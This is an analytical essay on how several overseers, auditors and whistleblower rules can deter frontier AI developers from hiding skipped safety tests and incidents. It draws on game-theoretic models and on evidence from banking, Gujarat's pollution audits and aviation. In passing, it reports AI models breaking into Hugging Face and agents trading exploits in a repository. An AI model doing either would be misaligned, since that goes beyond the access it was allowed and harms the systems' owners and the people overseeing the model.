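Incident reports are supposed to make up for what inspectors can't see, but they depend on the company that had the incident. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the European Union had learned of it from "a company blog post". *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports his criticism and his demand that the AI Office use its powers more actively.

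Environmental regulators also rely on self-reports, which researchers generally treat as accurate. Blundell and colleagues explain in an appendix footnote that the expected penalty for deliberately deceiving the regulator is far greater than the penalty for the emissions violation itself, so a plant with a leak does better to admit it. Under California's law, by contrast, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework and up to another $1 million for a forbidden false statement about it, so lying adds very little to the risk.

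Suppose that admitting to an incident would cost a developer $5 million in lost sales and legal fees. A $1 million fine for hiding it would not be enough to make reporting the better choice, but the risk of a leak might be. If an exposed cover-up would cost the developer $100 million in lost customers and lawsuits, and there is a 10% chance that someone inside the company will reveal it, then concealment costs $10 million on average and the developer reports the incident.

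That makes whistleblowers more important than their place at the end of most statutes suggests. They have already seen the evidence, so an agency with a good informant can spend far less on an inspection and be much surer of finding something. Suppose each employee who knows about a violation has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If n employees know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 9.5% for 20 employees and 39% for 100. Even with three employees it is 1.5%, which is enough to deter the $20 million violation if the developer expects the maximum EU fine.

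Assuming independence is unrealistic, since colleagues share loyalties and a fear of losing their jobs and shares. If one stays silent, the rest probably will too. But the calculation does identify the two things a whistleblower law can affect, which are how many people can safely report and how likely each is to do it.

Critics of SB 53 say its whistleblower protections fall short. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The Act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who found agents trading exploits in a software repository might not qualify, and would then have to rely on general employment law. Outside contractors do a good deal of testing, but the Act's protection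 doesn't cover them because they are not employees.

Because the Act protects only safety staff who report problems, a developer can avoid protected reports by keeping those staff from finding out. If three people know about a skipped test and none of them works on safety, nobody who could report it is protected. The narrow definition does have some logic, since safety staff are the most likely to understand what they see, and a developer could reasonably worry about protecting every employee who misreads a log and takes it to the press.

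The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, a complaints channel for the public, and another channel for companies that build on someone else's model. These companies may be useful because they have the technical staff to notice a fault in the model and a commercial reason to complain about it.

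## Several overseers watching one firm

A developer that hides a skipped safety test from a state agency may also have to hide it from an auditor, the European Commission and its own board. If n overseers each independently detect a violation with probability p, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one detects it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, three independent overseers who each catch 30% of violations would together catch about 66%.

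Suppose a violation is worth $20 million to the developer, which would lose $40 million if caught. Deterring the violation takes a 50% chance of detection. One overseer with a 30% chance of catching it is not enough, but two such overseers working independently have a 51% chance between them. Several mediocre overseers can therefore do the job of one good one, which matters when good ones are hard to staff.

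The formula depends heavily on the overseers being independent. Suppose every overseer reads the same company filing, and half of all violations leave no trace in it. When there is a trace, each overseer spots it 60% of the time. Each overseer alone still catches 30% of violations, but together they catch far fewer than independent overseers would.

| Number of overseers | Chance of detection, independent evidence | Chance of detection, same filing |
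|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | Just under 50% |

No number of readers would deter this violation. Adding a fourth reader to the first three raises the chance of detection from 47% to 49%. Instead adding an evaluator who tests the model directly, with the same 30% chance of success as each reader, raises it to 63%.

A common-mode failure is a fault that disables every backup at once. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of the DC-10 airliner, which had three hydraulic lines for safety, all running through a part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. American AI oversight has an equivalent weak spot in its reliance on what developers report about themselves.

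Layered oversight works better if overseers share what they find. Say California has a 10% chance of detecting the $20 million violation and would fine the developer $1 million, while the European Commission has a 5% chance and would fine it $150 million. If they work separately, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 1 + 0.05 × 150 = $7.6 million. If each would alert the other, and the same conduct broke both laws, the developer would pay both fines whenever either caught it. The chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5%, so the expected penalty rises to $21.9 million, which is enough to deter the violation without either body hiring more inspectors or raising its fine.

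### Buying the silence of two regulators

A regulator that finds a violation can also keep quiet about it in return for a favour, which economists call collusion. The favour might be a bribe, though a well-paid job later seems more likely in this industry. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that splitting the work among several regulators can make such deals harder to strike, even if none of them is especially public-spirited.

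Each regulator learns a different part of what the firm is hiding and doesn't know what the others have learned, so it can't tell how much its own silence is worth. Suppose a single regulator who sees everything knows that its silence is worth $20 million to the firm. It can ask for nearly that much. If two regulators split the job, the first one's silence is still worth $20 million when the second has found nothing, but only $4 million when the second has already reported a problem. The first doesn't know which is the case, so if it wants to be sure the firm will accept, it can ask for no more than $4 million.

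A government that wants honest regulators has to make honesty pay better than the favour, through salaries, bonuses or promotion. Beating two offers of $4 million costs the government less than beating one of $20 million. These numbers greatly simplify Laffont and Martimort's model, whose result depends on the assumption that regulators make offers the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. In this example, a regulator willing to risk refusal would ask for the full $20 million.

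Oversight can also be divided by time. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) compares one body that monitors a firm before and after an accident with two bodies, one for each period. A single monitor has a long relationship with the firm and can spread favours over many occasions, which makes them easier to hide. With separate monitors, the firm and the first monitor know that the second may expose both the violation and their bargain after an accident. Preventing collusion then costs less, so the government can afford more monitoring both before and after accidents.

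Canada made roughly this change in aviation. For years its Department of Transport set safety standards, ran airports and air traffic control, licensed carriers, and also investigated accidents. Concern about the department's independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. Hiriart and colleagues contrast this with the US Department of Energy, which merged its offices for safety standards and safety oversight. They doubt the merger was wise.

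Europe's AI Office is closer to the old Canadian arrangement. It supervises developers before anything goes wrong and is also the body they answer to afterwards, so an independent check has to come from courts or other countries. However, having several overseers can also make corruption worse. Hiriart and colleagues cite work by Shleifer and Vishny in which several officials each demand a bribe and the total becomes excessive, but think it fits countries with weak institutions better. All of these results are theoretical and concern regulators who would take bribes to stay silent, so they are less informative about regulators who are honest but busy.

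### Waiting for someone else to inspect

Busy regulators may hope that another regulator will do the work. Suppose an inspection costs the overseer that carries it out c, and every overseer receives a benefit b if anyone inspects, where b is greater than c. Unlike in the earlier inspection game, an inspection here is always worth its cost, so a sole overseer always inspects. When there are several, each would prefer to receive b without inspecting. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

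Suppose each of n overseers fails to inspect with probability q. An overseer that inspects gets b − c for certain. One that doesn't inspect still gets b, unless all n − 1 of the others have also failed to inspect, so its average payoff is b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). In an equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, these two payoffs are equal:

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody inspects is qⁿ, or **(c/b)^(n/(n−1))**. The next table uses c/b = 1/4, meaning that an inspection costs a quarter of what it is worth to each overseer.

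| Number of overseers | Chance that a given overseer inspects | Chance that nobody inspects | Average number of inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 1.46 |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 1.43 |

Five overseers together spend almost 50% more on inspections than one would, and the developer still escapes inspection 18% of the time. As the number of overseers grows, the chance that none of them inspects approaches 25%.

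The same game has other equilibria, in which one overseer always inspects and the rest never do. The overseers can't coordinate on one of these without knowing whose job it is to inspect. Assigning the job leaves no overseer worse off than in the equilibrium with random choices, where each gets b − c on average. The assigned overseer still gets b − c, and each of the others gains c.

Real overseers are less alike than the modelled ones. One agency usually has more to lose from a disaster on its watch, and may inspect regardless of what the others do. But several models raise the same concern about free riding. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) finds that assigning more people to a task any one of them could do can make an organisation less reliable, because each may leave the work to the others.

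Norman sees the same thing in NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspects they missed the fault partly because there were so many of them. That is a guess about a single accident, and the reviewers might also have missed the fault because they all relied on the same drawings.

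*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) examines when a government should want overlapping agencies. In its model, a politician chooses how many agencies to give a task to, and the agencies have their own policy preferences and choose how hard to work. Overlap can help a politician whose goals differ from the agencies' goals. It helps less if even one agency has goals similar to the politician's, and free riding can make several agencies less effective than one. Overlap can also be unnecessary if the politician can take the task away from an agency that does it badly.

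For frontier AI, this suggests asking whether at least one overseer has both the will and the means to check developers. A legislature that trusts its own agency would probably do better to give it more inspectors than to create a second agency. A state that expects the federal government to do little has a much better reason to pass its own law, and it can't take oversight away from a federal agency that neglects it.

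### When an extra guard is an extra risk

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan sets out Sagan's three reasons and tests them in a computer simulation.

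The first reason is a different kind of common-mode failure, in which the backup causes the disaster. A second aircraft engine helps if the first stops. Adding a third and a fourth makes it less likely that all will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and bring down the plane. Similarly, every additional guard is another person terrorists might recruit. The second reason is shirking, as in the volunteer's dilemma. The third is overcompensation, where people take more risks because they trust the backup.

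All three have plausible counterparts in AI. Every outside evaluator with access to an unreleased model is another place it could be stolen from. If each has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, ten evaluators have a 9.6% chance of at least one. The outside firm's mistake in Meta's safety test is a real case of a checker adding a risk. A safety team might also approve a doubtful launch because federal reviewers will see the model next, while the reviewers assume the company would never have sent them a model it doubted.

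In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, managers hire guards whenever security seems too low. Without side effects, security climbs to the level they want. But if the guard force grows while the managers' capacity to supervise it stays fixed, infiltrators become more common. Security rises at first, then falls before reaching the target, and the managers respond by hiring still more guards. Shirking makes this worse. Overcompensation leaves the site more exposed to infiltrators, but doesn't cause a decline by itself.

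The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how often real sites have this problem, since Ghaffarzadegan had to assume how infiltration grows with the number of guards. Some specialists thought Sagan had exaggerated the drawbacks of backups. More guards also allow a site to require two people for every sensitive task, so that no insider can act alone. In the simulation, the harm came from adding guards without adding supervision. An AI regulator could guard against this by limiting how many outsiders have access to a model and checking their security before adding another.

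### Different demands on the same staff

Overseers can interfere with one another even when each does its job. Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986) analysed situations in which several parties with different aims each try to influence one agent's choices. It found that parties acting separately often get a different result from the one they would have chosen together.

Suppose a developer has 100 weeks of staff time for safety tests. Federal officials care about hacking, as in the June 2026 order, and a state agency cares about biological weapons. If both make mild demands, the developer spends 50 weeks on each risk. If only one is strict, the developer takes 30 weeks from the other's risk, then spends 20 of them on testing for the strict side's risk and ten on extra reports. If both are strict, the developer spends 20 weeks on reports and splits the remaining 80 evenly between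 the two risks. The cells show the weeks of testing for hacking and then for biological weapons.

| | State makes mild demands | State makes strict demands |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officials make mild demands | 50, 50 | 20, 70 |
| Federal officials make strict demands | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

Each overseer gets more testing of its own risk by being strict, whatever the other does. So both are strict, and each ends up with 40 weeks of testing when it could have had 50. The developer may be right to complain about red tape, even though neither overseer is asking for anything unreasonable.

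There is some evidence that overlap raises costs. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues studied partnerships between governments and private contractors in China and found that overlap among agencies was associated with higher compliance costs for the contractors. In Martimort's (1999) theoretical model, in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, a firm with two regulators produces less efficiently than it would with one, but it also keeps less of the profit it makes from knowing more than they do. Martimort argues that governments separate regulators because governments have trouble keeping their promises, as the regulator did in the inspection game.

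Several remedies follow from these models. Overseers can assign duties, so that everybody knows who inspects which developer and when. They can also appoint a lead regulator to collect one set of documents and settle conflicting demands. That deals with both free riding and the 20 weeks of reports, but if the other overseers see only what the lead regulator passes on, they again share one source of evidence, and the firm has only one regulator to win over.

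Overseers would probably do better to share one standard filing but investigate separately. California, New York and Illinois could all accept the same filing, while one body tests models, another interviews staff and a third investigates incidents, and each shares its findings with the others. The three states have already divided some of the work, but none has taken on model testing.

### Two examiners at the same bank

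Layered oversight is much older in banking than in AI, and it has sometimes failed badly. Washington Mutual, with about $300 billion in assets, became the largest bank failure in American history in 2008. A congressional investigation largely blamed slow corrective action, which it attributed to inconsistent oversight by the bank's two federal regulators.

One failure can't show whether two regulators are generally worse than one. Comparing banks under different regulators doesn't settle it either, because banks can choose their regulator, and weak banks may choose a lenient one. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by using a 1994 law under which state and federal examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on how the bank is doing, so the paper can compare the ratings that the two kinds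 of examiner gave the same bank under the same rules.

Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. A poor rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and stop it from merging or opening branches. The study covers 1996 to 2010 and follows banks rated 1 or 2 at their previous examination, since only those banks qualified for the rotation.

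In a 2013 manuscript of the study, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. For downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so they were partly undoing the federal downgrades. On average, a bank's rating worsened by 0.07 points at the first federal examination and improved by 0.05 at the state examination that followed. Federal and state examiners differed most in their ratings of management, where examiners have the most discretion.

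Banks responded to federal examiners by reporting more bad loans and lower profits, and by holding more capital. Their reported expenses, profits and bad loans began to shift in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which Agarwal and colleagues call window-dressing. The true gap in strictness may therefore be larger than the ratings show, because banks had already adjusted their reports before the stricter examiners rated them.

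The consequences mostly suggest that state regulators were lenient, not that federal examiners were too harsh. Lending grew no more slowly under the federal examiners. A bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank", with a rating of 4 or 5, if its federal ratings had been worse than its state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual. States with a wider gap also had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of their bailout money. Agarwal and colleagues caution that lenient regulators weren't assigned to states at random, and that the best number of problem banks isn't zero, because a banking system that never takes risks lends too little.

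Before the rotation began, state and federal examiners both oversaw each bank in every period, but afterwards they took turns. Compared with similar banks outside the scheme, the rotating banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans over the next two years. Since the rotation is unlikely to have made them healthier, supervision had probably become more lenient. Taking turns saved money, but it also left each bank with only the more lenient examiner for a year or more.

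This complicates the advice to assign duties. The rotation solved the volunteer's dilemma, because somebody inspected every bank on schedule. The remaining problem came from what the examiners wanted. State examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak. A one-standard-deviation rise in state unemployment widened their gap with federal examiners by around 50%. States that spent more of their budgets on training, or had more experienced examiners, were closer to the federal standard.

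Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of a job. State regulators were stricter where examiners more often left for the financial industry, possibly because those states employed more capable people. This is mildly reassuring about staff moving between AI companies and their overseers, though a few closely connected companies may offer stronger temptations than thousands of small banks.

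The local economy is the more worrying parallel. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. If California's officials behave like bank examiners, they will find it hardest to be strict when the industry is in trouble and cutting jobs, which may also be when developers are most tempted to skip tests. Officials in New York, Illinois and Brussels have less at stake in their local economies. This is a good argument for having several overseers that the simple detection formula leaves out.

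The formula also assumes that a new overseer can't make oversight worse. In banking, a state examiner could make it worse because each new rating replaced the last. Overseers of AI developers mostly reach separate verdicts, so a clean audit in Illinois wouldn't cancel a fine in California. Letting a favourable result from one body count as proof of compliance for all the others would be a mistake, because it would remove that protection.

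### Rules for developers and for the firms that adapt their models

Companies can also free ride on one another. A frontier developer often sells its model to another firm, which adapts it for hospitals, lawyers or banks. Governments can regulate the developer, the adapter or both. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model this choice in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a rule for one company changes what the other does.

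The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the adapter, or both. The developer then invests in the model's safety and performance, and the adapter decides how much to add. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance. Costs rise with the square of the investment, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

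In the simplest worked case, each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the developer and the adapter split equally. Adding x units of safety costs a company x². Without regulation, each company adds safety until its marginal cost, 2x, equals its ½ share of the marginal revenue, which happens at x = 0.25. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5. The same calculation applies to performance, which the regulator does not constrain.

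Suppose the regulator requires the adapter's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below the 0.5 it already reaches. The developer now knows that the adapter must reach 0.4 whatever happens, so it can stop contributing to safety. Its share of the revenue falls by 0.05, from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves its whole safety cost of 0.0625. The adapter then does all the safety work and stops at the legal minimum, so the rule lowers safety by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4.

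With these numbers, the developer gains by cutting its contribution to zero once the adapter's minimum exceeds 0.375. Between 0.375 and 0.5, the minimum makes the product less safe than it would be with no rule. Other rules in the same game have very different effects. The payoffs below include the profit from performance.

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for finished product | Developer contributes | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Adapter's payoff |
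|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| None | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

A strict rule for the adapter alone raises safety, but it leaves the adapter with almost no profit, and a slightly stricter one would drive it out unless the developer helped. Setting rules at both levels doesn't guarantee a safer product either. In the fourth row, both companies face a minimum, but the product is less safe than it would be without regulation because the developer's minimum is so low that the developer can cut back on safety.

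In the last row, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Each would have liked to invest 0.5 if it could trust the other to do the same. Without a rule, the developer knows that the adapter would add only 0.25 when its turn came, even if it had promised 0.5. The law makes that promise believable, which gives both companies a reason to support suitable rules. Laufer and colleagues calculate that this pair of minimums gives the two companies the highest combined payoff.

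Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any costs of this general form, some weak rule for the adapter lowers safety whenever both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. In their simulations, the problem remained even when the companies could bargain over how to split the revenue. In another version of the paper, one developer supplies adapters in three fields, and a single minimum for all the adapters makes the products less safe in two of them. Adding a minimum for the developer raises safety in all three above its level without regulation.

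The model leaves out several things that matter for frontier AI. It assumes that everyone obeys the rules, so there is no inspection problem. Its mathematical results cover one developer and one adapter, without rivals who might win customers by offering a safer product. It also assumes that adapters can only add safety, although in practice adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. Finally, it treats safety as one quantity that either company can supply. A hospital software firm can check a chatbot's medical advice, but it can't easily prevent theft of the underlying AI model or find out whether that model helps people make pathogens. Rules for the adapter therefore can't replace rules for the developer on those risks.

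The American state laws on frontier models set no minimum safety level for developers. If one of these states adds a mild safety standard for AI products in hospitals or banks, its rules will resemble the case in the second row of the table.

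## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they check

Under both the Illinois law and the White House accord, the developer chooses and pays its outside auditor. The auditor may lose the client by writing a harsh report, but faces consequences for a lenient one only if somebody exposes it.

Suppose a developer has skipped an important safety test. The auditor can do thorough work and report the omission, or do very little and write a clean report. Let R be the future profit the auditor expects to lose by reporting the omission, and e the money it saves by doing less work. Let x be the probability that somebody exposes the clean report, and L what exposure would cost the auditor in fines, lawsuits and lost business. Honest work pays better when **x × L > R + e**.

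Suppose the client is worth $8 million in future profit to the auditor and has a 50% chance of leaving after a harsh report, so R is $4 million. Thorough work costs an extra $1 million. A lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $10 million. These figures are all invented, and the table gives them in millions of dollars.

| Arrangement | Gain from leniency (R + e) | Expected loss from exposure (x × L) | Auditor does better by being |
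|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5% × 10 = 0.5 | Lenient |
| Random assignment | 0 + 1 = 1 | 5% × 10 = 0.5 | Lenient |
| Random assignment and a better fee from a common fund | 0 + 1 = 1 | 5% × 14 = 0.7 | Lenient |
| Repeat checks on one audit in five | 4 + 1 = 5 | 24% × 10 = 2.4 | Lenient |
| Legal liability of a further $50 million | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5% × 60 = 3 | Lenient |
| Random assignment, common fund and repeat checks | 0 + 1 = 1 | 24% × 14 = 3.4 | Honest |

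Random assignment removes R, because the client can't replace a strict auditor with a friendlier one. It doesn't change e, so the auditor may still skip the work. A common fund stops the client from rewarding a good result through the fee. Better pay raises L, because the auditor has more to lose if the regulator bars it. Repeat checks raise x. Liability also raises L, but a small audit firm can't pay out more than its assets and insurance cover.

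The frontier AI market makes R unusually large. If a specialist auditor has five developers as clients, losing one could cost it a fifth of its income. L is large too, because the auditor might lose the other four if it is exposed. But it would lose the first client soon, and the others only if somebody found out.

### An experiment in Gujarat

Economists have tested an arrangement very close to the last row of the table. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm they hire. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. An audit firm could not check the same plant for more than three years running, and it could lose its certificate for false reports. Even so, auditors and plants said that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200. Plants paid about $480 on average,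 while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants over two years. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
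- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

Where plants still chose their own auditors, the auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for particulates, an air pollutant. Repeat checks found 59% of readings above the limit. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below it, where a regulator is unlikely to investigate.

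| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants the researchers had assigned them to. So the improvement didn't come from attracting better auditors.

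In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants also influence the average, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

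The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. One hint that pay mattered is that reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors jumped just as the accuracy bonuses began, although actual pollution there seemed to be falling. Duflo and colleagues argue that some of the changes would not work alone. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with repeat checks.

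Honest reports mattered in Gujarat because the regulator acted when they showed violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants at least once. An honest audit that leads to a $1 million fine would give a large AI developer much less reason to change than the risk of losing utilities gave those plants.

### Bond ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. While investors paid Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging issuers, its ratings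 rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where R would be largest or a favourable rating most useful to the client.

This doesn't establish which set of ratings was more accurate. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) comes closer by examining the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch gained ground, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. Competition normally improves a product for the customer, who in this case was the borrower. In the formula, a third agency raises R because a disappointed client can go elsewhere.

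The conflict is more extreme in aviation, where a firm's own employees do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of a manufacturer's staff to do certification tasks on the agency's behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software on two of the aircraft reacted to faulty readings from a single sensor by pushing the nose down, and the resulting crashes killed 346 people.

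The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found several instances in which authorised Boeing employees had failed to pass important information to the FAA. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the authorised staff who responded said they had felt undue pressure. These employees had no client to lose, but a harsh finding could displease the managers who controlled their careers. There is also a case for delegation. The FAA has relied on it for decades while flying became very safe, and Boeing's staff knew the aircraft better than the agency did. But delegation that works for routine approvals may fail on the part that managers are most anxious to get approved.

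Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed the FAA as a model for AI regulation, with mandatory testing by a qualified third party and power to block a release, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). A legislature that follows this proposal would need to decide how much of the FAA's delegation to copy along with its powers.

### What would a repeat check of an AI audit measure?

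Two people who sample the same chimney within two weeks should get roughly similar readings, and Gujarat's law set a limit of 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre to compare them with. But there is no agreed unit for the risk that a model will help someone make a pathogen, and two competent evaluators may reach different answers because one wrote better prompts or spent longer on the problem.

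This weakens the remedy that probably accounted for much of the improvement in Gujarat. If a second evaluator finds a danger that the first one missed, the first can reply, perhaps truthfully, that the danger was hard to find. So x stays low even though somebody repeated the work. An evaluator can also be lenient without writing anything false, by choosing easier tests.

A second auditor can check some facts about AI safety nearly as easily as smoke emissions, such as whether a company ran a test on the date it gave, which version of the model it tested, and whether it reported an incident on time. Illinois's audits mostly cover facts like these. According to the Assembly committee, the auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary material and must describe any important departures from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The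 lead auditor signs the report, and the state's attorney general can read it. A false report on such facts would be fairly risky for the auditor, but even an honest one wouldn't settle whether the model is dangerous.

A regulator could also test evaluators by arranging for a model to contain a hidden fault and recording which of them report it. This would test honesty as well as skill only if the evaluators believed that the model was an ordinary one from a paying client. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) that whoever employs a monitor should secretly change something and see whether the monitor reports it.

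The small number of developers and auditors is another difficulty. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms and hundreds of similar plants in its first year, so an unusual plant or a weak auditor didn't matter much. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and every repeat check would give another outside body access to a valuable unreleased model. Trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" when they opposed a 2025 version of California's auditor bill. That is a reason to build up the profession before relying on it, but many auditors are unlikely to enter it until somebody has to hire them.

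The central result does carry over. Auditors respond to who selects them and whether anyone checks their work. The same audit firms told the truth more often under better incentives, so California need not find unusually honest auditors.

### Paying auditors to catch unsafe companies

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) presents a model in which paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails to encourage thorough work. Fifty auditors each choose whether to invest in good methods. The AI companies see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to work safely. A company that skips safety work moves faster and is more likely to win the market, but it risks a disaster.

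In the paper's main example, using good methods leaves an auditor 1 unit worse off before any government payment. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. The government can't directly tell good auditors from poor ones. It either pays a bounty of 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company, or pays every auditor 1.2 units and takes the money back from those that missed one. The cells show the auditor's payoff.

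| What companies do | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Payment with take-back, good auditor | Payment with take-back, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Work safely only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always work safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The middle row matters most. When a good auditor arrives, companies behave, so there is no one to catch and no bounty to collect. The auditor has paid for good methods and earned nothing, so it stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the auditor collects it only when it catches someone. With the other scheme, a good auditor keeps its payment when companies behave and a poor one loses it, so good methods are profitable as long as the payment exceeds their extra cost.

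This is much like the problem in the inspection game, where inspectors who deter everyone find nothing and lose their funding. Bova et al. propose paying for the deterrent whether or not it catches anyone.

In Bova et al.'s model, auditors and companies copy more successful peers and occasionally try a strategy at random, rather than working out the best one. The paper calculates how often the whole population ends up in each pattern of behaviour. Bounties had a negligible effect. The payment with take-back produced many more good auditors and safer companies, but the gains were not permanent. Once companies always work safely, a poor auditor earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2 (bottom row of the table), so auditors become less careful and unsafe work returns.

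Strict auditing slows useful work for little benefit if the real risk is low, and governments rarely know the risk of a new technology in advance. In the paper's main example, catching about 60% of unsafe companies gave the best balance.

Two of the paper's assumptions are important for frontier developers. The first is that the government eventually discovers which unsafe companies an auditor missed, which requires the government to monitor incidents itself. The second is that the model matches auditors with companies, so no company can choose a lenient one. The benefits also became weaker when Bova et al. reduced the AI market from 50 companies to 10, and the frontier has fewer than 10.

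### California's auditors and everyone else's

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 sets up a public registry by January 2029 and from then on bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

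SB 813 only partly addresses conflicts of interest. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses at reasonable market rates, but may not agree to terms that make the payment depend on the result. This prohibits a crude form of bribery but barely changes R, because a developer that fails an assessment can still hire a different verifier next year.

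Applicants also propose their own benchmarks and methods. An earlier draft would have created a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, but the final law only requires working groups to discuss standards. The agency can suspend a verifier for conflicts of interest or misrepresentations in its reports, but it will find it harder to act against one that proposes a fairly undemanding method and follows it.

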